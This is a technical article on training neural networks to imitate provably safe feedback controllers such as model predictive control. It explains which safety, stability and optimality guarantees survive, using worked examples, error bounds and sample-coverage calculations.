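# Replacing a Feedback Controller with a Neural Network: Which Formal Guarantees Carry Over

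## Replacing a controller with a neural network: the parts and the claim

A feedback controller is a program or device that repeatedly measures a physical system and, after each measurement, sets the system's inputs, such as a motor's voltage, a valve's opening, or an aircraft's rate of turn. For many controllers, engineers can prove long-run properties, for instance that a reactor never overheats or that a car never hits the one in front. Some of the controllers with the best proofs are slow to compute or need a lot of memory, so engineers often train a small, fast neural network to imitate the original controller and then install the network in its place. However, the proof applies to the original controller, and training compares the two at only finitely many points. Whether the proof still holds with the network installed depends on several conditions, each of which can fail separately.

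### The feedback loop and a small example

The plant is the physical system being controlled, or a mathematical model of it. Its state is a list of numbers that describes its current condition well enough to predict the effect of a given input. For a car following another, the state can be the gap and the relative speed. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write the plant as x⁺ = f(x, u, w), where the next state x⁺ depends on the current state x, the control input u and a disturbance w. A control law, or policy, is a function that turns the state into an input. The plant and controller together form the closed loop, in which the input changes the state and the new state determines the next input.

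A plant with a single number as its state is enough to show most of what can go wrong:

x⁺ = 1.2x + u, with the requirement that |x| ≤ 1 at all times.

With no control (u = 0), the state grows by a fifth at every step. Starting from 0.5, it passes through 0.6, 0.72 and 0.864, then exceeds the limit on the fourth step. Now let the original controller, the *reference controller*, be u = −0.7x. The loop becomes x⁺ = 0.5x, so the state halves at every step. A *replacement network* trained to imitate this law will output −0.7x plus some approximation error e(x), which makes the new loop x⁺ = 0.5x + e(x). The law is too simple to need a neural network, but every guarantee in the example can be worked out by hand.

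### Which controllers engineers replace, and why

The most common candidate for replacement is model predictive control (MPC). At every step, an MPC controller takes the current state, uses a model of the plant to predict the effect of different input sequences over a short future (the horizon), and solves an optimisation problem to find the sequence that minimises a chosen objective while respecting all limits on states and inputs. It applies only the first input, then measures the state and solves the problem again. Many versions also require the predicted state to end the horizon inside a set where a simple backup law is known to work. Much of the theory behind MPC's guarantees depends on this terminal condition.

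This optimisation has to finish before the next input is due. *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control* (Gonzalez Arango, Asadi and colleagues, 2023) describes this as the main obstacle to using MPC, above all for fast plants, cheap embedded processors and the nonlinear or robust variants. One remedy, called explicit MPC, is to solve the problem in advance. For a linear plant with a quadratic cost and flat-sided constraint sets, the optimal law is piecewise affine, which means that the state space splits into regions, each with its own simple formula. The controller only has to look up which region the state is in and apply that region's formula. However, the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of constraints, and a longer horizon means more constraints. Gonzalez Arango and colleagues note that the tables outgrow the memory of embedded controllers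 or become too slow to search. A network trained on solved examples needs little storage and can cut computing time by several orders of magnitude.

In some systems, the original controller is a lookup table from the start. ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, advises the aircraft to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or to do nothing. Its designers computed the advice offline by dynamic programming and stored it in a table. A set of neural networks later compressed the table by a factor of about 1,000, according to *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022).

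Tables also come out of automatic synthesis, where an algorithm builds the controller and its proof together. Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2023), in *Neural Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis and Deployment*, work with a method of this kind:

1. Divide the state space into a grid of cells and the inputs into a finite list.
2. For each cell and input, compute every cell in which the plant could land, whatever the disturbance does.
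3. Work backwards from the target. Add any cell from which some input forces the plant into the cells already collected, and record that input.
4. Stop when no new cell qualifies.

The result is a table of valid inputs for every cell from which success is certain, and its size grows exponentially with the number of state variables. For a car model with five state variables (two for position, plus heading, speed and turn rate), the table held 1.69 billion state–input pairs and took up about 47 GB. Majumdar and colleagues trained a network of about 1.5 MB to replace it. The network picked an invalid input at roughly 0.45% of the states, so they stored the valid inputs for those states in a separate table of exceptions, which overrides the network. Because they checked every cell, the network and the exceptions together succeed from exactly the same starting cells as the original table. They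 say the guarantee is lost without the exceptions.

A control envelope gives a set of permitted actions in each state rather than a single action. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, use adaptive cruise control as their example. The envelope always permits full braking. It permits zero acceleration, or some other value within the car's limits, only when the current gap and relative speed satisfy certain inequalities. A proof shows that any controller choosing within the envelope avoids a collision, however long the trip. Here a network is used to learn which permitted actions are good by other standards, such as energy use or not falling too far behind, rather than to save computing time or memory.

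### What the closed loop must do

A proof needs a specification, a precise statement of the behaviour required. Schoellig and colleagues explain that checking whether the current state satisfies the limits is not enough for safety, because some states satisfy every limit but lead unavoidably to a violation. A car one metre behind a lorry and closing at 100 km/h has not yet hit it, but can no longer avoid doing so. Proving safety therefore involves finding an *invariant set*, a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once inside. If such a set lies within the limits, every trajectory that starts in it is safe for all time. In the example, the reference loop sends every state between −1 and 1 to a state between −0.5 and 0.5, so the interval [−1, 1] is invariant.

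An MPC controller can fail because its optimisation problem has no solution. Applying the inputs it planned can lead to a state from which no input sequence satisfies the constraints, leaving it with no input to apply. *Recursive feasibility* rules this out by guaranteeing that if the problem has a solution now, it will have one at every later step. A replacement network outputs a value whether or not the problem is feasible, so the property has to be restated as an invariance claim that the closed loop with the network never leaves the set of states in which the original problem has a solution.

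Stability is about where the state ends up. A resting point, say zero, is *asymptotically stable* if trajectories that start near it stay near it and converge to it. Formally, |xₖ| ≤ β(|x₀|, k), where xₖ is the state after k steps and β is a function that grows with the initial distance and shrinks to zero as k increases. For the reference loop β is simply 0.5ᵏ|x₀|. Real plants suffer disturbances that never stop, and for these the usual notion is *input-to-state stability*:

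|xₖ| ≤ β(|x₀|, k) + γ(largest disturbance so far).

The effect of the starting point fades as before, but the second term remains. Because γ is an increasing function with γ(0) = 0, the state eventually stays close to the target when the disturbance is small and converges to it as usual when there is no disturbance. This definition is important for replacement networks because one can treat the network's error as another disturbance.

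Some tasks, such as "reach A within ten seconds and always avoid B", need a richer language because they combine a deadline with a standing prohibition. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes temporal logics for such requirements. Linear temporal logic adds operators such as "always" (□), "eventually" (◇) and "until" to ordinary logic. Signal temporal logic also adds time intervals and numerical thresholds. It can express the example as ◇[0,10] A ∧ □ ¬B, which means that the state is in A at some moment in the next ten seconds and outside B at every moment.

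Signal temporal logic also assigns each trajectory a robustness value, which measures by how much the trajectory satisfies or violates the formula. This is different from tolerance to controller error. For the requirement |x| ≤ 1, a trajectory's robustness is its smallest distance from the limit. The reference trajectory that starts at x = 1 therefore has robustness zero, but the controller could be wrong by as much as 0.5 at that point without pushing the next state outside the limit.

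### Properties of the network and properties of the loop

Everything in the list above is a closed-loop property, but much of the work on verifying neural networks is *open-loop*. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) defines open-loop verification as proving a property that relates a network's inputs to its outputs and does not involve the plant.

ACAS Xu is the standard example. Bak and Tran quote a property that researchers have checked on its networks: if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft, the network commands a turn. This property does not guarantee that no collision ever happens, which is what the operator wants, because that also depends on how the aircraft responds to the turn and on what the system advises in the seconds that follow. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021)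 raises the same objection to checking hand-written input–output properties.

In the small example, a controller can satisfy an open-loop property and still drive the state out of bounds. The reference law u = −0.7x and the law u = +0.7x both satisfy "|u| ≤ 0.7 whenever |x| ≤ 1", but the second turns the loop into x⁺ = 1.9x, which takes the state out of bounds from x = 0.6 in one step.

A property of the network alone can still be enough if someone derives it from the plant. One example is "whenever |x| ≤ 1, the output u lies between −1 − 1.2x and 1 − 1.2x". This property also involves only inputs and outputs, but it is the condition |1.2x + u| ≤ 1 rearranged, so any network that satisfies it keeps the state within the limit forever. The two bounds are a control envelope for this plant. Teuber and colleagues use the same idea on much harder systems. They prove the envelope safe once, with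 the physics included, and then need only an open-loop check that the network stays inside it.

### The inheritance claim

Close imitation is attractive because it seems to make all this unnecessary. If the reference loop is provably safe and the network does nearly the same thing, the new loop would seem to be safe too. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2026) makes a careful version of this claim, that its networks "provably inherit the safety and stability guarantees" of the MPC controller they imitate.

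*Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) states that small approximation errors alone do not generally guarantee constraint satisfaction or stability. Gonzalez Arango and colleagues say that MPC's guarantees are lost unless the approximation method is designed to keep them. Part of the problem is that training reduces an average error. Ferlez and Shoukry (2021) point out in *Assured Neural Network Architectures for Control and Identification of Nonlinear Systems* that a safety specification is usually binary, meaning the controller either makes the system safe or doesn't. A network with a very low average error can therefore still violate the specification because of its error at one state.

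A valid argument from the old proof to the new loop needs five premises.

1. *The reference controller meets the specification with margin.* Margin is how much disturbance or error the reference loop tolerates before the specification fails. The law −0.7x has plenty. The law −0.2x gives x⁺ = x, which also keeps |x| ≤ 1 for ever, but at the edge of the interval any outward error breaks the limit.

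2. *The network matches the reference controller at sampled states.* Suppose it reproduces −0.7x exactly at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

3. *The match extends to every state the new loop can visit.* Nothing so far constrains the network at x = 0.75. If it outputs 0.4 there instead of −0.525, the next state is 1.3. The words "the new loop" matter as well, since the network's own errors can carry the plant to states that the reference loop never reached and that nobody sampled.

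4. *The remaining error does not break the specification.* The answer can differ from one specification to another. A constant error of 0.1 leaves the state safely inside [−1, 1], but it also pushes the state away from zero whenever it arrives there, so asymptotic stability at zero is gone.

5. *The deployed system is the one analysed.* If the real plant multiplies the state by 1.8 rather than 1.2, a flawless copy of the reference law gives x⁺ = 1.1x and the state escapes.

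Ordinary training and testing show only that the network agrees with the original controller at sampled states. Alsmeier and colleagues first fix the permitted error, ε, and build an MPC controller that tolerates input errors up to ε. They then derive conditions under which the network stays within ε of that controller between training points as well as at them. These conditions depend on how densely the data cover the state space and on Lipschitz constants, which bound how fast each controller's output can change as the state changes. Under these conditions, recursive feasibility and input-to-state stability carry over to the network. The guarantees still assume that the model matches the plant, and they demonstrate the method on a simulated chemical reactor.

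Imitating a controller also uses up its robustness margin. Ferlez and Shoukry start from a controller that satisfies a specification robustly and has a known Lipschitz constant, and they compute a network size large enough that some choice of weights meets the same specification. Their result guarantees neither that the network meets the specification robustly nor that training will find those weights.

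Majumdar and colleagues avoid the problem of states between samples because their grid-based table has finitely many cells and they checked the network on all of them. Their guarantee still depends on the accuracy of the grid model, which in their experiments they built from sampled trajectories and which is correct only with a stated confidence. Bak and Tran analyse ACAS Xu assuming perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory and an intruder that flies straight. They concede that a real system would have to cope with much worse, but argue that it should at least be safe under ideal conditions.

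## Which properties survive a bounded control error

Suppose that engineers have solved the separate problem of certifying a *uniform error bound* ε, meaning that the network's output differs from the reference controller's by at most ε at every state in some region. They must still show what this bound implies for the specification, and the argument differs for safety, stability, tasks with deadlines and optimality.

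### Safety, settling and exact convergence

In the small example, the loop with the network is x⁺ = 0.5x + e(x). If |e(x)| ≤ ε whenever |x| ≤ 1, then

|x⁺| ≤ 0.5|x| + ε.

From any state between −1 and 1, the next state has magnitude at most 0.5 + ε, so the interval is invariant if ε ≤ 0.5. The error bound holds only inside the interval, but the state starts there, and at each step the bound keeps the next state there too.

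Applying the inequality k times gives

|xₖ| ≤ 0.5ᵏ|x₀| + 2ε(1 − 0.5ᵏ),

where the 2 is the sum 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, because each old error halves at every step while a new one arrives. The state therefore settles within 2ε of zero. This is input-to-state stability with the network's error as the disturbance.

A constant error ε rules out exact convergence to zero, because the state ends up at 2ε, however small ε is. Convergence can still fail even if the network is exactly right at the target. For example, suppose the network's error is 0.6x for |x| ≤ 0.1, and 0.06 with the same sign as x further out. This error is zero at x = 0 and its size never exceeds 0.06. But near zero the loop is x⁺ = 1.1x, which pushes the state away from zero until it settles at 0.12 or −0.12.

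An error that shrinks fast enough with the state restores convergence. If |e(x)| ≤ c|x| with c < 0.5, then |x⁺| ≤ (0.5 + c)|x| and the state goes to zero. Rawlings (2025), in *Nonlinear model predictive control*, points out that under input-to-state stability the state converges exactly whenever the disturbance goes to zero. This is less helpful for a replacement network, because its error depends on the state and may go to zero only if the state does. *Characterizing Robustness in Nonlinear Optimal Control* (2026), which deals with errors in the plant model rather than in the controller, also uses a bound that grows with the state instead of a constant one. An engineer who needs exact convergence therefore has to limit the slope of the error near the target as well as its size.

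### Turning control error into a state disturbance

The same reasoning works for nonlinear plants with many state variables. Alsmeier and colleagues write the loop with the network as

x⁺ = f(x, κ(x) + e) = f(x, κ(x)) + w,

where κ is the MPC law and w is the difference that the control error makes to the next state. Let L_fu be the plant's Lipschitz constant with respect to its input, so that changing the input by s moves the next state by at most L_fu·s. Then ‖w‖ ≤ L_fu·ε. Robust MPC is a family of methods for coping with exactly this kind of bounded disturbance, so its theorems now apply to the network. Alsmeier and colleagues credit an early neural-network version of the idea to a 2018 paper by Hertneck, Köhler, Trimpe and Allgöwer.

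The robust MPC they use makes its predictions as if there were no disturbance, but keeps the predicted states away from the limits. How far away depends on how wrong a prediction can be. After one step, the real state can differ from the predicted one by L_fu·ε. Each further step multiplies the existing difference by at most L_fx, the plant's Lipschitz constant with respect to its state, and adds another L_fu·ε. After n steps the difference is at most

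rₙ = L_fu·ε·(1 + L_fx + … + L_fxⁿ⁻¹) = L_fu·ε·(L_fxⁿ − 1)/(L_fx − 1).

Constraint tightening requires the optimiser to keep the state predicted n steps ahead at least rₙ inside the state limits. It must also keep every planned input at least ε inside the input limits, so the network's error cannot push the actual input past them.

This choice of rₙ is what makes recursive feasibility work. Suppose the optimiser found a plan at the last step. It can build a valid plan for the current step as follows:

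1. Drop the input that has already gone to the plant and keep the rest of the old plan.
2. Start from the real state, which differs from the predicted one by at most L_fu·ε. Over n further steps this difference grows to at most L_fxⁿ·L_fu·ε.
3. Compare this with the room available. The old plan kept the state for that moment rₙ₊₁ inside the limits, while the new plan needs only rₙ, because the moment is now one step closer. The difference rₙ₊₁ − rₙ is exactly L_fxⁿ·L_fu·ε, so the old inputs still fit.
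4. Add one input at the end. The old plan finished in the terminal set, and the disturbance may have moved its end point slightly outside. If the end point is still in a somewhat larger set, from which the backup law returns to the terminal set in one step, use the backup law's input.

The last step sets an upper bound on ε. The terminal set contains the states whose terminal cost (the optimiser's cost for the end of the plan) is at most α_v, and the larger set allows a cost of up to α. If L_v is the Lipschitz constant of the terminal cost and the horizon is N steps, the condition is L_v·L_fxᴺ⁻¹·L_fu·ε ≤ α − α_v. When it holds, the network keeps the plant in the set of states where the MPC problem has a solution, and the loop is input-to-state stable.

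The network inherits these properties from the tightened controller, though, so if the existing MPC has no allowance for input errors, engineers have to redesign it before they train the network.

Tightening can remove much of the usable state space. In a drone example from the same work, the altitude may range from −20 to 40 m, the vertical speed from −25 to 25 m/s and the thrust from −30 to 30 N. Alsmeier and colleagues allow the network a thrust error of 3 N, which changes the speed of a 1 kg drone by up to 0.15 m/s per 0.05 s time step. Their random disturbance adds only 0.001, so the network's error accounts for nearly all of the tightening. With L_fx = 1.05 and a horizon of 30 steps, the tightening reaches r₂₉ ≈ 9.4. Subtracting this from both ends of each range cuts the usable altitude range by about 31% and the speed range by about 37%. The target altitude is 25 m, and by the same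 formula, a horizon of 38 steps would put it outside the tightened range at the last constrained step.

Much of this estimate is an artefact of the formula, which assumes that errors grow at the same rate in every direction. Without drag, which would only reduce the effect, a constant thrust error of 3 N changes the drone's position by about 3 m and its velocity by about 4.4 m/s over 29 steps, whereas the formula gives 9.4 in each direction.

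It also leaves out the controller's reaction to deviations. In the small example, the plant without control multiplies every deviation by 1.2 at each step, so the formula gives r₁₀ ≈ 26ε, and an error bound of 0.04 already leaves no permitted states ten steps ahead. The actual loop halves deviations at each step and tolerates ε = 0.5. Tube-based MPC builds a feedback law into the predictions to recover some of the lost tolerance. Alsmeier and colleagues mention it as a possible remedy, but warn that adding feedback does not by itself stop the growth, since one must also prove that the deviations shrink under that feedback.

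Their chemical reactor example is wasteful in a different way. They set ε to 0.05, a tenth of the input range, and with a ten-step horizon the formula then removes about a quarter of the permitted range of each concentration. The network's largest error in 16,000 evaluations along simulated trajectories was 0.00086, and neither controller broke a constraint. Engineers have to leave a margin for the error they can certify, which here was almost sixty times the largest error they observed.

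### Tasks written in temporal logic

For a specification such as "reach A within ten seconds and always avoid B", there may be no single invariant set to work with. An alternative is to compare trajectories by their robustness values in signal temporal logic. To compute this value, or score, one works from the inside of the formula outwards:

- A basic condition has the form μ(x) ≥ 0, and its score at a given time is μ(x). For |x| ≤ 1, μ(x) = 1 − |x|.
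- "Not" reverses the sign of the score. "And" takes the smaller of two scores and "or" takes the larger.
- "Always" takes the smallest score over its time interval, and "eventually" takes the largest.

A trajectory with a positive score satisfies the formula, and one with a negative score violates it.

Suppose that the trajectory under the network always stays within a distance D of the reference trajectory, and that every μ has Lipschitz constant at most L_μ. Each basic score then differs by at most L_μ·D between the two trajectories. A minimum or maximum changes by no more than the largest change among its inputs, and reversing a sign doesn't alter the size of a change. So however deeply the formula nests its operators, the final score falls by at most L_μ·D. If the reference trajectory scores more than L_μ·D, the network's trajectory also satisfies the formula.

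D is easy to bound when the reference loop is contracting, which means that it brings any two trajectories closer together by a factor λ < 1 at each step. If dₖ is the distance between the network's trajectory and the reference trajectory after k steps, and both start at the same state, then

dₖ₊₁ ≤ λdₖ + L_fu·ε, and therefore dₖ ≤ L_fu·ε/(1 − λ).

In the small example, λ = 0.5 and L_fu = 1, so D = 2ε. The task is to bring |x| down to 0.1 within four steps while always keeping |x| ≤ 1. Starting from 0.8, the reference loop passes through 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The score for reaching the target is 0.05 and the score for staying within the limit is 0.2. The score for the whole formula is the smaller of the two, 0.05. Any ε below 0.025 keeps D below this score, so the task is still completed. The requirement to stay within the limit forever, taken alone, still holds with an error twenty times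 as large.

The trajectory that starts at x = 1 has a score of zero, so this argument allows no error for it. The requirement that the state is exactly zero can never have a positive score, which is the same problem as with exact convergence, expressed in temporal logic. The requirement that the state eventually comes within r of zero and stays there survives, provided that r > 2ε.

Contraction is also stronger than stability. A robot that can pass a pillar on either side may reach its goal from every starting point, but two trajectories that start close together can go round different sides. A small control error may then send the robot round the other side, far from the reference trajectory but still safe. The distance argument fails in this case, even though the robot completes its task. When λ > 1, the recursion still gives a bound for a fixed number of steps k, L_fu·ε·(λᵏ − 1)/(λ − 1),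 which is useful only for short tasks.

### Bounding the distance between the two loops

*Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Through Keep-Close Approach* (Zenati and Aouf, 2026) bounds the gap between the two loops without assuming that the reference loop contracts. It also allows the real plant to differ from the model, for instance through time delays or neglected dynamics. A preprint with the same title (Zenati, Aouf and colleagues, 2023) gives the details.

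They start both loops at the same state and subtract one from the other, so the deviation begins at zero. What drives it is the difference between the network's output in its own loop, π(y), and the reference controller's output in the other loop, π*(ŷ). They split this difference by adding and subtracting π(ŷ):

π(y) − π*(ŷ) = [π(y) − π(ŷ)] + [π(ŷ) − π*(ŷ)].

The bracket on the right is the imitation error, measured only along the reference trajectory. The other bracket is the difference between the network's outputs at two points, which by the mean value theorem equals some slope of the network times the deviation. So the network's own feedback has to keep the deviation small. In the small example, the deviation obeys d⁺ = (1.2 + s)d + e, where s is a slope of the network. If all slopes lie between −1.0 and −0.4, the factor multiplying d is at most 0.8, and the deviation can reach 5ε instead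 of 2ε. A network can match the outputs well along the reference trajectory and still have slopes that make the bound much worse.

For the parts they cannot model exactly, they use integral quadratic constraints. These are inequalities that the input and output of an uncertain component must satisfy when accumulated over time, whatever the component does in detail. Combined with a Lyapunov function (an energy-like quantity that measures distance from the desired behaviour), the constraints lead to a matrix inequality that a computer can solve. The solution is a number γ with

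‖y − ŷ‖ ≤ γ·√(‖y‖² + ‖ŷ‖²), and hence ‖y − ŷ‖ ≤ (2γ/(1 − γ))·‖ŷ‖,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of a signal's squared size accumulated over the whole run.

For a simulated single-link robot arm, Zenati and colleagues obtain γ ≈ 0.057, so the deviation is at most 12% of the reference signal in this norm. The ratio that γ bounds peaked at about 0.045 and 0.051 in their two test runs, so the bound is fairly tight. In a second example, they train a network to copy Apollo-style guidance for a Mars landing. The bounds are about 10%, 20% and 16% for the three position coordinates and between 1% and 2.5% for the velocities.

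The preprint plots two landing runs and captions one as a failed landing, yet that run's trajectory also stays inside the bound. A landing depends on position and speed at one particular moment, while the norm accumulates deviation over the whole descent, so a deviation that is small overall can still occur at that moment. The preprint also contains a theorem on the largest momentary deviation, which is the D that the temporal-logic argument needs, but the software used could compute only the accumulated version.

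The bound is also proportional to the reference signal, so it can hold only if the network's error is zero when the reference output is zero. A constant offset would move the plant even when the reference loop is at rest. For the lander, the preprint bounds the error by a multiple of the velocity, which satisfies this condition. For the arm, it reports only that the error stays between −0.2 and 0.2, which does not by itself rule out an offset.

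### Reference controllers with no margin

All of these arguments need the reference loop to tolerate some error, but a stable loop under *nominal* MPC, which treats its model as exact, may tolerate none. Grimm, Messina and colleagues (2003), in *Examples of zero robustness in constrained model predictive control*, constructed nonlinear MPC loops that are asymptotically stable but have no robustness. In these loops, arbitrarily small disturbances can keep the state far from the target forever, even though the state stays well inside the region where the optimisation has a solution. The examples have either state constraints or a terminal constraint combined with a short horizon. A journal version followed as *Examples when nonlinear model predictive control is nonrobust* (2004).

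A plant with two state variables, a and b, is enough to show how a terminal constraint can do this. Let the input u lie between 0 and 1, and write r = √(a² + b²) for the distance from the target at zero:

a⁺ = a(1 − u), b⁺ = u·r.

The controller in this example is MPC with a horizon of two steps, a cost of r² per step and the constraint that the state be exactly zero at the end of the horizon. If a is not zero, only one plan meets this constraint. It applies u = 1, which moves the state to (0, r), and then u = 0, which moves it to the target. If a is zero, the optimal plan applies u = 0 and reaches the target in one step. The state therefore reaches the target from anywhere in at most two steps and never moves further away from it.

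Suppose the controller is replaced with a network that is exact when a = 0 and otherwise outputs 1 − ε|a|, so its error is at most ε for |a| ≤ 1. Under this network, a shrinks extremely fast but never becomes exactly zero, so the network keeps making the first move and never makes the second. Starting from (0.5, 0) with ε = 0.01, the state ends up about 0.4975 from the target and stays there. With ε = 0.1 it ends up about 0.47 away, so the more accurate network does worse. A network trained on random samples would probably fail for a simpler reason. In a random state, a is almost never exactly zero, so every training example would have the label 1. The network could learn the constant 1 with no error on any sample, and the state would never get closer to the target.

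The failure occurs because the optimal cost is discontinuous. It is 2r² when a ≠ 0 but only r² on the line a = 0, which runs through the middle of the state space. The stability proof relies on this cost falling at every step. In the reference loop, it falls because the first move puts the state exactly on the line. If an error leaves the state just beside the line, the cost does not fall.

Grimm and colleagues stress that zero robustness can occur only if both the optimal cost and the control law are discontinuous somewhere inside the feasible region, and that it never occurs for linear plants with convex constraints. Teel notes in *Discrete Time Receding Horizon Optimal Control* that the MPC law is frequently discontinuous for nonlinear plants, so engineers can't rule out zero robustness just because their controller has worked in simulation.

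The margin can still survive when the optimal cost jumps. In *Inherent robustness of discontinuous MPC*, Allan and Rawlings (2018) study the plant x₁⁺ = x₁ + u, x₂⁺ = x₂ + u³, with a horizon of three steps. Its optimal cost jumps along the curve x₂ = x₁³/9, which runs into the target, but they prove that the loop is robust. After one move, the state is always in the set from which it can reach the target in two more moves, and the distance between this set and the curve grows with the distance from the target. Close to the target, a small disturbance can still carry the state across the curve, but the jump in cost there is also small.

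Only a discontinuous law can stabilise this plant. The usual networks compute continuous functions, so none of them can make this loop asymptotically stable, whatever their size. More generally, if the reference law jumps by an amount J, a continuous network must differ from it by at least J/2 somewhere near the jump. No uniform error bound below J/2 is therefore possible, even when the reference controller has a large margin.

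Engineers can often get a margin by changing the MPC problem. Griffith and Biegler (2015), in *Reformulating Nonrobust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, made three of the published zero-robustness examples robustly stable by replacing their hard inequality constraints with penalties in the cost. Allan, Bates and colleagues (2016), in *On the inherent robustness of optimal and suboptimal MPC*, prove that if the problem has a continuous model and cost, no hard state constraints, and a terminal region around the target rather than a single terminal point, then the loop tolerates all disturbances up to some δ > 0. The theorem does not cover the two-step example, because that example must hit the target exactly.

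The theorem establishes that a δ exists, but not how large it is. That is enough to reassure someone running the original controller, but much less helpful to someone replacing it, who needs to know whether a particular ε is small enough. Constraint tightening is more conservative than necessary, but it gives a numerical bound on the error.

### Optimality

MPC is popular partly because its inputs are close to the best available, and a replacement network gives some of this up. In the small example the loss can be worked out exactly. The law u = −0.7x minimises the sum of 0.56x² + u² over all future steps, and the minimum is 1.4x₀². If the network adds errors e₀, e₁, e₂, … along the way, the total rises by

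2.4(e₀² + e₁² + e₂² + …).

The added cost grows with the square of the error because the cost curve is flat at its minimum. A single error of 0.1 at x = 1 raises the total cost by less than 2%, and halving the error cuts the added cost to a quarter. An error that never dies out adds a small cost at every step, so the total becomes infinite and only the average cost per step is still a meaningful measure.

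The square law fails when the best input lies at a limit. If the best action is to brake as hard as possible, the cost curve still slopes at that point, so braking slightly less hard raises the cost by an amount proportional to the shortfall. Tightening the constraints reduces performance further because the network imitates the solution to a more restricted problem. Alsmeier and colleagues compare their networks with the tightened controllers that produced the training data, so their simulations do not measure the performance lost to tightening.

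Stability doesn't require the best input. Allan and colleagues prove their result for a controller that accepts any feasible plan whose objective value is no higher than that of an initial guess, which the controller usually builds by shifting the previous plan forward one step. So the distance to the reference controller's input is a rather poor measure of a network's quality, since a network can choose a very different input that is just as good.

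The reverse can happen too, as Milios, Wabersich and colleagues (2025) explain in *Statistically Consistent Approximate Model Predictive Control*. A nonlinear MPC problem may have several equally good solutions, and the solver may return different ones at neighbouring states. Training the network to minimise the squared difference from the solver's output then pulls it towards the average of these solutions, which can be far from all of them. For example, if a vehicle can pass an obstacle equally well on the left or the right, the average steers it straight into the obstacle.

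To remedy this, they first fit one network to the MPC's optimal cost as a function of the state. They then train the controller network to choose inputs that minimise the immediate cost plus the estimated optimal cost from the next state onwards, counting violations of the state constraints as part of the cost. They show that minimising this sum exactly makes the closed loop input-to-state stable, with the error in the estimated cost as the disturbance, provided that the state stays where the MPC problem has a solution. They extend this result to networks that only approximately minimise the training objective. In their simulations, the method performed better than ordinary imitation.

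## From agreement on sampled states to agreement at every state

Everything in the previous section depended on a uniform error bound. Training lowers the average error over the samples, and engineers can then compute the largest sampled error, but neither the average nor the maximum bounds the error at states between the samples.

In the small example, suppose the training data give the reference law u = −0.7x at 40 states spaced 0.05 apart, from −0.975 to 0.975. Suppose the network also outputs −0.7x everywhere except between the neighbouring samples 0.875 and 0.925, where it adds a triangular spike that rises from zero to 0.6 at x = 0.9 and falls back to zero. The average and the largest error on the samples are both zero. But at x = 0.9 the network outputs −0.03 instead of −0.63, so the next state is 1.2 × 0.9 − 0.03 = 1.05, which exceeds the limit.

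Three extra neurons can produce this spike. The error averages only 0.0075 over the interval from −1 to 1, and about 0.2% of starting states break the limit in one step, so a few dozen random tests would probably miss the violation. Adding samples cannot rule out a spike, because a narrower one can fit between any two of them. A proof also needs a bound on how the two controllers' outputs can vary between samples.

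### The covering bound

The usual choice is to limit how steep they are. Let κ be the reference law, with Lipschitz constant L_ref, and let κ_NN be the network, with Lipschitz constant L_NN. Let ε_D be the largest error on the samples, and let δ be the coverage radius, so that every state x in the region has some sample xᵢ within distance δ. The error at x splits into three parts:

κ(x) − κ_NN(x) = [κ(x) − κ(xᵢ)] + [κ(xᵢ) − κ_NN(xᵢ)] + [κ_NN(xᵢ) − κ_NN(x)].

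The opening bracket is the change in the reference law between the sample and x, which is at most L_ref·δ. The middle bracket is the error at the sample, at most ε_D. The last is the change in the network's output, at most L_NN·δ. By the triangle inequality, the size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes, so

‖κ(x) − κ_NN(x)‖ ≤ ε_D + (L_ref + L_NN)·δ.

Alsmeier, Theiner and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks*, turn this around to plan the data before training. If the MPC tolerates an error of ε, the samples must have a coverage radius of at most

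δ = (ε − ε_D)/(L_ref + L_NN).

The network with the spike has slopes as steep as −24.7. With δ = 0.025, the bound on its error is 0.025 × (0.7 + 24.7) = 0.635, which is valid but too large to help because the loop tolerates an error of only 0.5. If the engineers keep the network's slope below 1 in magnitude, four samples at ±0.25 and ±0.75 are enough, with a coverage radius of 0.25. Even with an error of 0.01 at the samples, the error everywhere is at most 0.01 + 1.7 × 0.25 = 0.435.

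The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that the two outputs move apart as fast as possible between the sample and x. It gives 1.4δ even for a perfect copy of the reference law, which has zero error everywhere.

### How many samples it takes

Halving δ doubles the number of samples along each axis, so with n state variables it multiplies the total by 2ⁿ. One way to place the samples is to divide the region into cubes of side s and put a sample at the centre of each. The corners of a cube are s√n/2 from its centre, and this distance can't exceed δ, so s can be at most 2δ/√n. A region of width W along every axis then needs about (W√n/(2δ))ⁿ samples.

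The table below uses W = 0.4 and δ = 0.0060, the values from the reactor experiment described next. The last column assumes one processor thread and 20.73 ms per MPC solution, the average in that experiment.

| State variables | Samples per axis | Total samples | Time to solve the MPC at all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 34 | under a second |
| 4 | 67 | 20 million | 5 days |
| 7 | 89 | 44 trillion | 29,000 years |

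Some arrangements need fewer samples than a cubic grid, but still far too many to be practical in seven dimensions. The extra samples add work only before deployment, however, because the finished network's running time does not depend on how many samples it was trained on.

### The reactor experiment

Alsmeier and colleagues carried out the whole procedure on the simulated chemical reactor from the previous section. Its state consists of four concentrations, each limited to between 0.05 and 0.45 mol/L, and its input is the concentration of one chemical in the feed. They worked as follows:

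1. They placed a grid of 21 points per axis over the permitted states, 194,481 points in total. The MPC solver found a valid solution at 60,626 of them, and these served as an estimate of the region to cover.
2. They measured the slope of the MPC law at 10,000 points in this region by changing the state slightly and solving again. The steepest slope gave L_ref = 3.1531.
3. They chose L_NN = 3.5, a sample error of at most ε_D = 0.01 and a total error of at most ε = 0.05. The formula then gives δ = 0.04/6.6531 ≈ 0.0060.
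4. They covered the estimated region with 6,417,883 samples and solved the MPC problem at every one.
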